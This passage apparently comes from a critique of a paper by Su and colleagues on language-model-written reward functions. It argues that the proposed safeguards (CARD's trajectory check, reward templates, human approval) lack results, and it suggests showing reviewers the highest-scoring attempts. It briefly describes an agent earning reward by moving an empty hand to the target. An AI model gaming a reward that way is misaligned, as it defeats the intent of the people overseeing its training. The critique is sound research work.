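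The paper proposes these safeguards but reports no results for them. It outlines five future experiments on performance, generalisation, adaptation, scale and readability, but none is designed to measure how many faulty rewards the safeguards would stop. Su and colleagues point to CARD as a model for the first safeguard and describe CARD's trajectory check as a language model judging behaviour. The check actually compares total rewards, so it provides no evidence about how well language models judge behaviour.

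Templates like those in Language to Rewards limit the rewards a model can express, and they can't guarantee that the model fills in the right object. For example, `set_distance_reward("hand", "target")` is valid even when the first argument should be `"cup"`.

How well human approval works depends on what the reviewer sees. Su and colleagues expect that people will be able to review goals stated in ordinary language. But a reviewer may approve the goal "move the cup to the target" when the code rewards moving the hand there instead. Reading the code is harder, and watching a video isn't always enough, as with Eureka's humanoid. Showing reviewers the recorded attempts that earn the most reward, including attempts by an agent trained on that program, might help. If the highest-scoring attempt showed an empty hand resting on the target, a reviewer would be unlikely to approve the program by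 mistake.
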